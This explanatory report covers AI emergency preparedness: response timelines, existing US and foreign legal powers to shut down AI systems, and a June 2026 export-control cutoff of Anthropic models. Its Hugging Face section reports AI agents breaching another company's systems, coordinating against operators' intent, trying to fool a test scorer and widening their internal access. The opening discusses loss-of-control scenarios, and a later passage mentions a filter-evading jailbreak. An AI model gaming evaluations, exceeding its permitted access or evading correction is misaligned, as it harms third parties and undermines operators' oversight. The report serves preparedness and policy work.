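# Preparing in advance for AI emergencies: standby capacity and pre-authorized powers

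## What does preparing in advance shorten, and what does it leave untouched?

Preparing for an AI emergency means building, storing, rehearsing or legally authorizing parts of the response beforehand, so that governments, companies and utilities can react faster once an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how ready the US federal government is, takes its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. One of its three scenarios is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it.

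The hardest version of that scenario involves a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. Almost any goal, hostile or not, is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and harder to reach after someone has switched the system off, so a capable enough system would have a reason to gather resources and avoid correction. How fast it could do so depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether takeoff would be fast, lasting days to months, or slow, lasting years. The worst outcome is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of the world even if everyone else acted together to prevent it.

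Legislatures usually need months to pass a law, and a factory that has never made a product may need longer to start making it. A fast takeoff might not leave that much time, which is the reason to do part of the response in advance. Response time is how long it takes from the first detectable sign of danger until a countermeasure takes effect. The warning window starts at the same sign and ends when no countermeasure would help anymore. A response works only if the response time is shorter than the warning window.

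### The steps of a response

Planners divide emergencies up in several ways. China's Emergency Response Law, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it, has four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, recovery and reconstruction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, works with detection, verification, response and recovery, much like the standard cycle for handling computer break-ins. Anyone who wants to know where the days go needs a finer division, because different people cause the delay at different points:

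1. **Detection.** Someone notices the sign and recognizes it as dangerous.
2. **Finding the source.** Investigators work out which system is responsible, who runs it and on which computers.
3. **Decision.** Someone picks a countermeasure and accepts the harm it will do.
4. **Legal authorization.** An official with the power to compel others gives the order, or a legislature first has to create that power.
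5. **Execution.** Engineers carry the order out until it takes effect.
6. **Recovery.** People restore whatever the incident and the countermeasure broke.

Strictly, response time ends with execution, but recovery is on the list because officials' expectations about it affect their decision to act. The most severe countermeasures Gruetzemacher considers are rapid shutdowns of power and production, which he expects would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He argues that officials will authorize such shutdowns more readily if they know the harm will be manageable. This is an argument rather than an empirical finding, but it is probably true.

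The steps can overlap, and a government in a hurry can skip some of them. But if it skips the search for the source and nobody knows which computers the system runs on, its remaining option is to cut off a great many unrelated computers. Gruetzemacher thinks such indiscriminate disruption may well prove necessary. Skipping the search therefore saves time but causes more damage, which makes the decision harder. Execution can also continue after it seems finished, because a contained system may start up again as soon as operators lift the restrictions, unless they have found and removed every copy.

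### What each kind of preparation shortens

Three of the four main kinds of preparation are pre-positioned capacity, meaning equipment, stocks, staff or technical controls put in place before an emergency so that nobody has to build or buy them during it.

*Stocks and standby production* are stores of food, medicines or spare parts, and factories that their owners keep ready to switch to emergency goods. They save manufacturing time, which shortens execution when a countermeasure needs physical goods and, more often, shortens recovery. Stored grain, for example, can feed people while the network is off but can't stop a misaligned AI.

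*Shutdown capability* is the technical means, built and tested beforehand, to carry out a shutdown order, which is a binding government instruction to slow, suspend or stop an AI system. Without it, engineers would have to build those means after the order was issued. *Taking control* (2023), an early proposal for an international AI body, included drills in which regulators would measure execution time, meaning how long they needed to halt a training run or withdraw access to a deployed system.

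Automatic shutdown shortens the response further. A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall past a set limit, and a nuclear reactor shuts itself down when a reading leaves the safe range. People have made the decision in advance, so detection triggers the shutdown directly. Gruetzemacher recommends these circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise. For a system that is working against its operators, he mostly prefers deliberate, escalating steps, because an adversary adapts and because a false alarm that cut a country's power would itself be a catastrophe. He allows automatic measures with extreme thresholds as a last resort. However, a hostile system in a fast takeoff also leaves the least time for deliberate steps.

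*Recovery capability* shortens the time needed to recover and, if Gruetzemacher is right, the time needed to decide. One example is black start, the ability to restart a power grid from total shutdown without outside electricity.

*Pre-authorized powers* are legal authorities that an official can use without new legislation. They shorten authorization, sometimes from months to hours. They do less to shorten the decision unless they come with a clear trigger, the condition that must be met before anyone may use them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Without a threshold, the delay moves from the legislature to the official who must decide whether to use the power. A complete scheme would combine a power with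 the means to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), does this.

None of the four helps much with the remaining steps, detection and finding the source, except the automatic circuit breaker, which covers only a narrow set of readings. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues note that a model may behave differently under test than in use. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

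### An example with numbers

Suppose the warning window is 30 days. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity the steps follow one another without overlap.

| Preparation in place | Detection | Source | Decision | Authorization | Execution | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 5 | 180 | 14 | 244 |
| Pre-authorized power | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 64 |
| Power and shutdown capability | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
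| Better monitoring only | 10 | 5 | 5 | 180 | 14 | 214 |
| Better monitoring and power | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 34 |
| All of these | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 21 |

The pre-authorized power saves six months of legislation, by far the longest delay in the table, but on its own it doesn't change the outcome, because detection takes 40 days and the window closes before then. If monitoring cuts detection to 10 days, the power becomes essential. The shutdown capability does too, because without it the response still takes 34 days, which is too long.

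The power can still be useful, because a faster response matters whenever the window is longer than the new response time but shorter than the old one. Cutting the total from 244 days to 64 would allow a response in time if the window were three or six months, as it might well be in a slow takeoff. Nobody knows the length of the window beforehand, so the value of a faster response depends on how likely the window is to fall in that range.

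Preparation could also lengthen the time available to respond. Gruetzemacher proposes, for example, physical controls that only people can operate for shutting down energy infrastructure, and hardware that rejects commands without cryptographic authorization. Such measures would make a decisive strategic advantage harder for an AI system to reach, and the longer it needs, the more time its opponents have to act. Nobody has tested this against a system capable of seeking such an advantage.

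### A real timeline: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models running with tools that let them act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack began on July 11, and roughly 700 of the agents were taking part by that afternoon.

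Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to unusual agent activity. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test. |
| July 5–7 | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI takes an internal system offline, rebuilds it and resumes its cyber tests. |
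| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack touched OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the test runs at 17:37. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely cause and informs Hugging Face. |
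| July 21 | OpenAI says so in public. |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI reports the workloads of the model family shut down, then stops all training and use of the main model involved. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. |

Legal authorization caused no delay, because OpenAI owned the agents and could have stopped them on any day without anyone's permission. Yet 22 days passed between the June 27 alert and the stop on July 19, interrupted by a short repair. The alarm worked, but the people who received it did not understand what it meant, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Some allowance for hindsight is fair, since a security team sees many alerts and most come to nothing.

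Finding the source was slow too. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly admitted its models were involved five days later. Even a government with a perfect shutdown power would not have known on July 16 which developer to send the order to. It could have ordered every large developer to stop everything, but it would then have faced the damage caused by acting without knowing the source.

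Responders needed about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert to make the first stops, while agents kept widening their access inside OpenAI's systems. The last known version of the model family did not go offline until ten days after the alert. OpenAI's responders did not end the attack on Hugging Face, which was already over by July 19. Hugging Face stopped it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. METR adds that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons its investigators could not establish.

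Having a vetted AI model ready might have helped with the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial AI models refused to analyse the company's attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where it would have expected days. It advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. To prevent incidents, OpenAI is hardening its research systems and training its models to behave better. It is also adding monitoring and alerts, which should speed up detection. For the decision step, it is writing severity levels that define which warnings staff must escalate, and settling who may pause or terminate a run.

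These dates are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI reported on its own response, and METR's investigators neither examined that response nor checked the company's report. The attack was also an easy case in one respect, since a single company could end it by switching off its own machines, and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than take over anything. A more capable system with larger aims might give fewer warning signs. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

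### What preparation costs

The most obvious drawback is that someone has to pay for the stocks, the idle factory and the night shift even in years when no emergency comes. Another is readiness decay, the gradual failure of unused preparations: medicines expire, maintenance lapses, trained staff leave, and the plan's telephone numbers go out of date. Decay is hard to see from outside because a full warehouse looks much the same whether or not its contents still work.

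Preparing in advance also creates a risk of abuse, mostly through pre-authorized powers, the cheapest preparation because they require no stored equipment. An official who can stop a dangerous model within hours can also stop a rival's or critic's model on a pretext. Foreign governments were already uneasy in July 2026. After the White House abruptly restricted new American models, Politico reported, citing Reuters, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

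## What can governments already order without a new law?

An American president could use several emergency powers against a dangerous AI system, but Congress wrote all of them before such systems existed. They were meant for wartime factories, foreign sanctions, radio stations and sensitive exports, so government lawyers would have to interpret each one broadly to cover AI.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, broadly surveyed existing government powers. They looked for powers that could support a permanent system for tracking and licensing frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, and concluded, in brief, that existing law could not support one. An emergency order, however, only has to stop one AI system once, and it may achieve that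 before any court rules on it.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is first in their ranking. This Korean War law, three of whose seven original titles are still in use, lets the president steer private industry for national defense. Congress has widened the definition of national defense to include homeland security, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection, so responding to an AI system that attacked hospitals or the power grid would almost certainly qualify. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

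Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government have its orders filled first. An agency rates a contract DO or DX, and the supplier must fill DO orders before unrated ones and DX orders before all others. The president only has to deem this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. For materials, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without real hardship in the civilian market. Six agencies hold the power by delegation. The Commerce Department covers everything the other five do not, including chips and cloud computing.

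An agency can issue a rated order within a day. Commerce's regulations normally give the supplier ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject it, but as little as six hours in an emergency. Wilfully refusing carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would not deter a large AI developer, though the possibility of prison might deter its executives.

A priority order could not switch off a running model, but it could displace one. Bullock and colleagues mention a proposal to give the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis, and a DX order for a data center's whole capacity would displace everything else running there. To stop a model this way, the government would rent thousands of chips and leave them idle. Nobody has used Title I of the Defense Production Act this way.

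Title I also contains a much broader power, to allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever way the president thinks necessary. In principle, an official could use it to reserve chips for developers who meet safety conditions, or to order other developers to do less dangerous work. Bullock and colleagues write that no one has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to allocate certain masks and gloves to domestic use, so exporters needed its approval to ship them abroad. This was a restriction, but its purpose was still to get more masks to American hospitals. Otherwise, officials kept to priority orders during the pandemic, for masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. If a president was that cautious with a virus killing thousands of people a day, it is hard to be confident that one would be bolder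 with an AI system whose danger experts still disputed.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president fund production capacity through purchases, purchase commitments, subsidies, loans and loan guarantees, but it gives him no control over a running AI model. For most of these funding methods, he must first determine that the product is essential to national defense and that the money is the most cost-effective and expedient way to secure it. The government can make awards quickly, as in April 2020, when the Defense Department spent $133 million under this title on mask production, but the capacity takes longer to arrive. When President Trump offered up to $150 million for oil refineries in October 2026, an industry adviser warned in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that refineries need "months and calendar quarters" to bring units back into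 service. Title III is therefore mostly useful before an emergency, to pay for pre-positioned capacity such as spare grid equipment.

Title VII contains the act's remaining powers. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" without first declaring an emergency. Section 708 gives competitors a defense against antitrust suits for actions they take together under an agreement approved by the president. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use such an agreement to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, or to pause together. In a slow takeoff this might be the most valuable part of the act, because a developer that fears losing its lead may be willing to stop if its rivals stop too. But section 708 only works with companies that agree to take part.

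The Trump administration has revived section 708 for other purposes. In a memorandum of June 11, 2026, the president found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*), which is the wording section 708 requires. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) later quoted an assistant secretary of defense who wanted suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude". He was talking about military supply chains, but the procedure for AI developers would be the same.

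Title VII also lets agencies train a reserve of outside executives and call them into government during an emergency (section 710). In 2024 the reserve had no active units even though the legal authority was intact, which is a clear example of readiness decay. Bullock and colleagues attribute the reserve's failure to underfunding and mismanagement since the Cold War.

### An act that keeps expiring

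Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has lately renewed it for months rather than years. The last long renewal ran for six years and expired on September 30, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) reports that the funding act containing the next renewal became law on November 12. These dates imply that the temporary powers lapsed for about six weeks.

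That renewal lasted only four months from the old expiry date. The defense authorization act for 2026 extended the powers to September 30, 2026, and another stopgap extended them to December 11, 2026, according to the draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) reports that Trump signed that stopgap on September 2. Lawmakers were still discussing a further one in late November, according to Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026).

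A power that officials describe as standing authority may not be in force when they need it. Section 708 is exempt from the expiry clause, so companies could still agree to pause during a lapse. The government, however, could not issue new priority orders or demand information under section 705.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the temporary powers to September 30, 2031. The responsible committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The bill would also narrow Title I by letting the president issue priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Today he can issue them on his own judgment. The change would make it clearer when Title I can be used. It would also add a short step in an AI emergency, since the president can declare a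 national emergency by signing a proclamation.

### Two attempts to use the act on AI

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in an October 2023 executive order to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or showed an intent to. The companies had to report how they trained the models and protected the training, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the models did in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order seems to have relied on section 705 of the act. Commerce had begun demanding reports by January 29, 2024, three months after the order.

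Republican officials and some industry groups argued that the act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues find both objections weak, because they regard safety testing as a normal part of making a sophisticated product, and section 705 does not require an emergency. They are less comfortable with the open-ended duration. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that even those would intrude on business owners' lives in peacetime.

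No court settled the matter, because Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term. A later president could restore the duty without Congress if section 705 is in force at the time. A register of who trains large models and who holds their weights would help investigators find the source of an attack, which Hugging Face could not do for days in July 2026.

In February 2026, the US government instead wanted fewer restrictions on an AI system. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, until a Friday afternoon to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. Officials threatened to cancel the company's contract, label it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to fully autonomous armed drones and mass surveillance. The Pentagon replied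 that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

Under the act, the government could have told Anthropic to supply a version of Claude without its built-in safety limits, or it could have struck the restrictions from the contract and used the existing model as it liked. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that nobody had ever used the law to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

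Commerce's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not already make, so Anthropic's right to refuse depends largely on whether Claude without its limits counts as a new product. The Pentagon could call it the same model with a few settings changed. Anthropic could answer that it is a new product because removing the limits means retraining and retesting the model. Even if Anthropic won that point, a president might override the right to refuse by executive order, because that right comes from the regulations rather than the act. Charlie Bullock and colleagues made this argument in 2024, while noting another scholar's doubts about whether Title I covers goods that a company does not normally supply. Bullock told AP that a lawsuit seemed realistic if neither side backed down.

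The Pentagon's position also had a weakness, since it is awkward to call a company a supply chain risk while claiming that its product is essential to national defense. By Thursday the Pentagon's spokesman was threatening only to end the partnership and apply the supply chain label. Hegseth applied the label after the deadline, and Anthropic challenged it in court. The question about the Defense Production Act remained unresolved.

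If the government can order a developer to remove safety limits from a model, it can presumably also order one to add them, or to deliver a version that can no longer hack. A ruling for Anthropic would have protected the company's restrictions, but it would also have weakened the government's power to give such orders in an AI emergency.

### Why a production law is bad at stopping things

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, but it doesn't normally let the government forbid a company to operate. An order for ventilators names a product, a quantity and a delivery date, and an inspector can count the boxes, whereas an order to stop running an AI model involves no product or delivery date. To check compliance, an inspector would have to establish that no copy of the model is running anywhere.

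The act's past uses would also give the government's lawyers little support. According to AP, it has been used outside wartime to keep gas and electricity flowing to California utilities, speed up the supply of baby formula during a shortage, and send food, water and temporary housing to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. These uses all increased or redirected supply. Bullock and colleagues argue that the wording of Title I is broad enough to allow more, and they may be right. But while a company that wanted to cooperate would not need an order, one that objected would ask a judge for an injunction, and the government would have to defend its boldest reading of the act within hours.

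The same record suggests that the act would help after a shutdown, or after an attack that damaged infrastructure. Priority orders could bring transformers, fuel and food to the places that needed them most, and could reserve computing power for investigators. These uses would shorten recovery and part of execution without stretching the meaning of the law.

### Sanctions, radio stations and exports

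The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the usual legal basis for American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. He can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has any interest. Such an order can take effect on the day he signs it.

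This would be a strong tool against a foreign developer. The president could forbid American cloud companies to rent it computers, which would in effect shut down any model it was running on them. The act is less suited to a model that an American company built and runs in Virginia. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign investors or customers, since the "any interest" requirement is easy to meet, but they would still have to explain how the threat came from abroad. The act also exempts informational materials. That exemption helped TikTok block a ban in court in 2020, and an AI developer might claim it for model weights. In February 2026, after Bullock and colleagues wrote, the Supreme Court narrowed the act by ruling that it does not allow tariffs.

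Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) is what people usually mean by an "internet kill switch". The power looks weaker than Bullock and colleagues suggested when they wrote that it might cover computers and servers, though they considered its use unlikely. Once the president has proclaimed a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency, subsection (c) lets him close radio stations and devices that emit radio waves across a wide band of frequencies. Almost all electronics emit such waves, including servers. However, the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", which a rack of AI chips is not. Congress added those words in 1951 because it feared that enemy bombers would steer by American transmitters.

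Subsection (d) covers wire communication and provides the better legal argument for closing internet cables and exchanges, but it applies only during war or a threat of war. The government would owe the owners compensation in either case. Even a successful order would only disconnect a model, leaving it running and not affecting copies elsewhere. No president has used section 706 on the internet, so nobody knows how long network operators would take to comply.

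Export controls are the most practical of these powers, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has trained staff who apply them every day. They require no declared emergency, only a national security or foreign policy reason. The bureau keeps a list of more than 3,000 kinds of goods, software and technology that companies need a license to send abroad, or to certain countries. It can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the chip designer Nvidia in 2022. Showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export.

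The main gap is that the regulations generally don't apply to software its maker has released to the public without restrictions, so the government can't use them to recall a model that anyone has been free to download. They also govern who receives a model rather than whether it runs. A developer under such an order could keep running the model on its own machines for its American staff, and OpenAI's agents were running inside OpenAI's own systems when they attacked Hugging Face.

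Export-control policy has changed more than the law has. In 2024 the controls applied mainly to chips and chipmaking machines. The Biden administration extended them to the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew that rule four months later. In June 2026, the Trump administration used an export-control order to cut off access to a frontier model.

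### Europe, Britain and Australia

Outside the United States, the European Union has powers written for AI models, Britain has powers that cover any emergency, and Australia has powers to protect critical infrastructure, mainly against cyberattacks.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act (2024), Article 93 | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, Part 3A |
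| Who acts | European Commission | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would cause serious delay | Home affairs minister, who needs the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister for direct intervention |
| Required finding | The measure is necessary and appropriate | An emergency threatens serious damage to welfare, the environment or security, and existing law is too slow or too weak | An incident affecting critical infrastructure threatens the country's stability, defence or security, and no other law offers an effective response |
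| What it can compel | The provider must restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Almost anything an act of Parliament could require | The operator must hand over information or take specified action, or government specialists step in |
| Built-in limit | Applies to models on the EU market | Regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven without Parliament's approval | An authorization lasts at most 20 days |

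Only the European power explicitly covers general-purpose AI models, which an emergency order would have to reach. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. If a provider ignores a demand, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is far larger than the $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act.

The European procedure is built for market supervision, though. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it acts, and Article 93 has no fast track for emergencies. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The July attack happened while OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, which suggests that some of the most dangerous moments may come in that period.

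Britain could move much faster. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, ministers can make emergency regulations within hours. These can prohibit specified activities and authorize the seizure or destruction of property, so they could easily cover an order to shut down a British data center. A loss of control over AI that threatened energy, communications or medical care would meet the act's definition of an emergency, but an AI system that was only behaving suspiciously probably would not. Ministers have also been reluctant to use the power. Even for the pandemic in 2020, they asked Parliament for a new Coronavirus Act instead.

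Australia's law, unlike the other two, lets the government step in itself when an operator will not or cannot handle a serious cyberattack. The minister can authorize the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to enter the company's premises, work on its computers and disconnect them from the network. This power could be used on a running AI model if the model was on computers that the law counts as critical infrastructure, a category that includes some data centers. It is the most intrusive of the three powers. While Parliament was considering it, large technology companies objected that outsiders who changed things inside a complex network during an attack could make the damage worse.

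The British and Australian powers are limited by geography, because most frontier models run in the United States, where neither government can send an inspector. Either government could shut down copies of a model on its own territory, and Britain could probably also block its residents' access, but the original would keep running until its American operator or the American government stopped it.

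## What happened when the United States used an existing power to cut off a frontier model?

In June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model by sending a letter to one company, Anthropic. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block requests that could help a cyberattack.

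### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad after the February dispute over military use of Claude. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second grievance, first reported by the Washington Post. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the June 9 release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

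Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its filters). Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

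Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got. Officials told Axios that they spent hours early on Friday asking the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic did not take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

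### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's letter relied on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a firm "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license for particular exports. To do so, the bureau must find an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in military intelligence work in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

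An "is informed" letter is confidential and takes effect immediately. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications need.

The letter could apply to people inside the United States because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, giving the technology to a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa is legally the same as sending it to France. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

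The order's wording allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Many requests also reach the model through other companies' software. According to a legal briefing published by Mondaq (2026), customers had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee or contractor could be using one indirectly. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, the safe way to comply was to cut off everyone. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' citizenship, it might have been able to limit the shutdown to the people the order covered.

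### Was the order legal?

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority for it was plausible, though much depended on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. The model's weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The model's answers might also qualify if they contained information necessary for developing or using controlled hacking software. But to ban all foreign access on that ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about that.

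Lutnick's letter went further and treated access to the model as an export in itself. The bureau had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A user who types a question never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to enormous numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations don't count giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though someone can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

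The order also covered Canadians and Danes, whose countries are not named in the military-intelligence provision. Lutnick's other legal basis, a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, avoids that problem but requires consultation between agencies and public notice. Charlie Bullock, who had surveyed these powers in 2024, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

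No court ruled on the legal basis for Commerce's letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports. Commerce could therefore send another letter on the same uncertain basis.

Rozenshtein's main objection would stand even if the government won in court. He called the letter "standardless" and argued that Congress would have to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington wanted to switch frontier models on and off. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, who would decide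 on restoring access, and by what criteria.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's side on X that weekend. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another official who described "begging them for hours". Officials said they left other companies' models alone because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on Jassy's phone call. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China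 had already used the jailbreak, but gave no evidence, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos-class models had hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. If Fable 5's filters kept those abilities from the public, a flaw in the filters was worrying even if the first thing it exposed was minor, because officials couldn't know on Friday afternoon what else it might expose.

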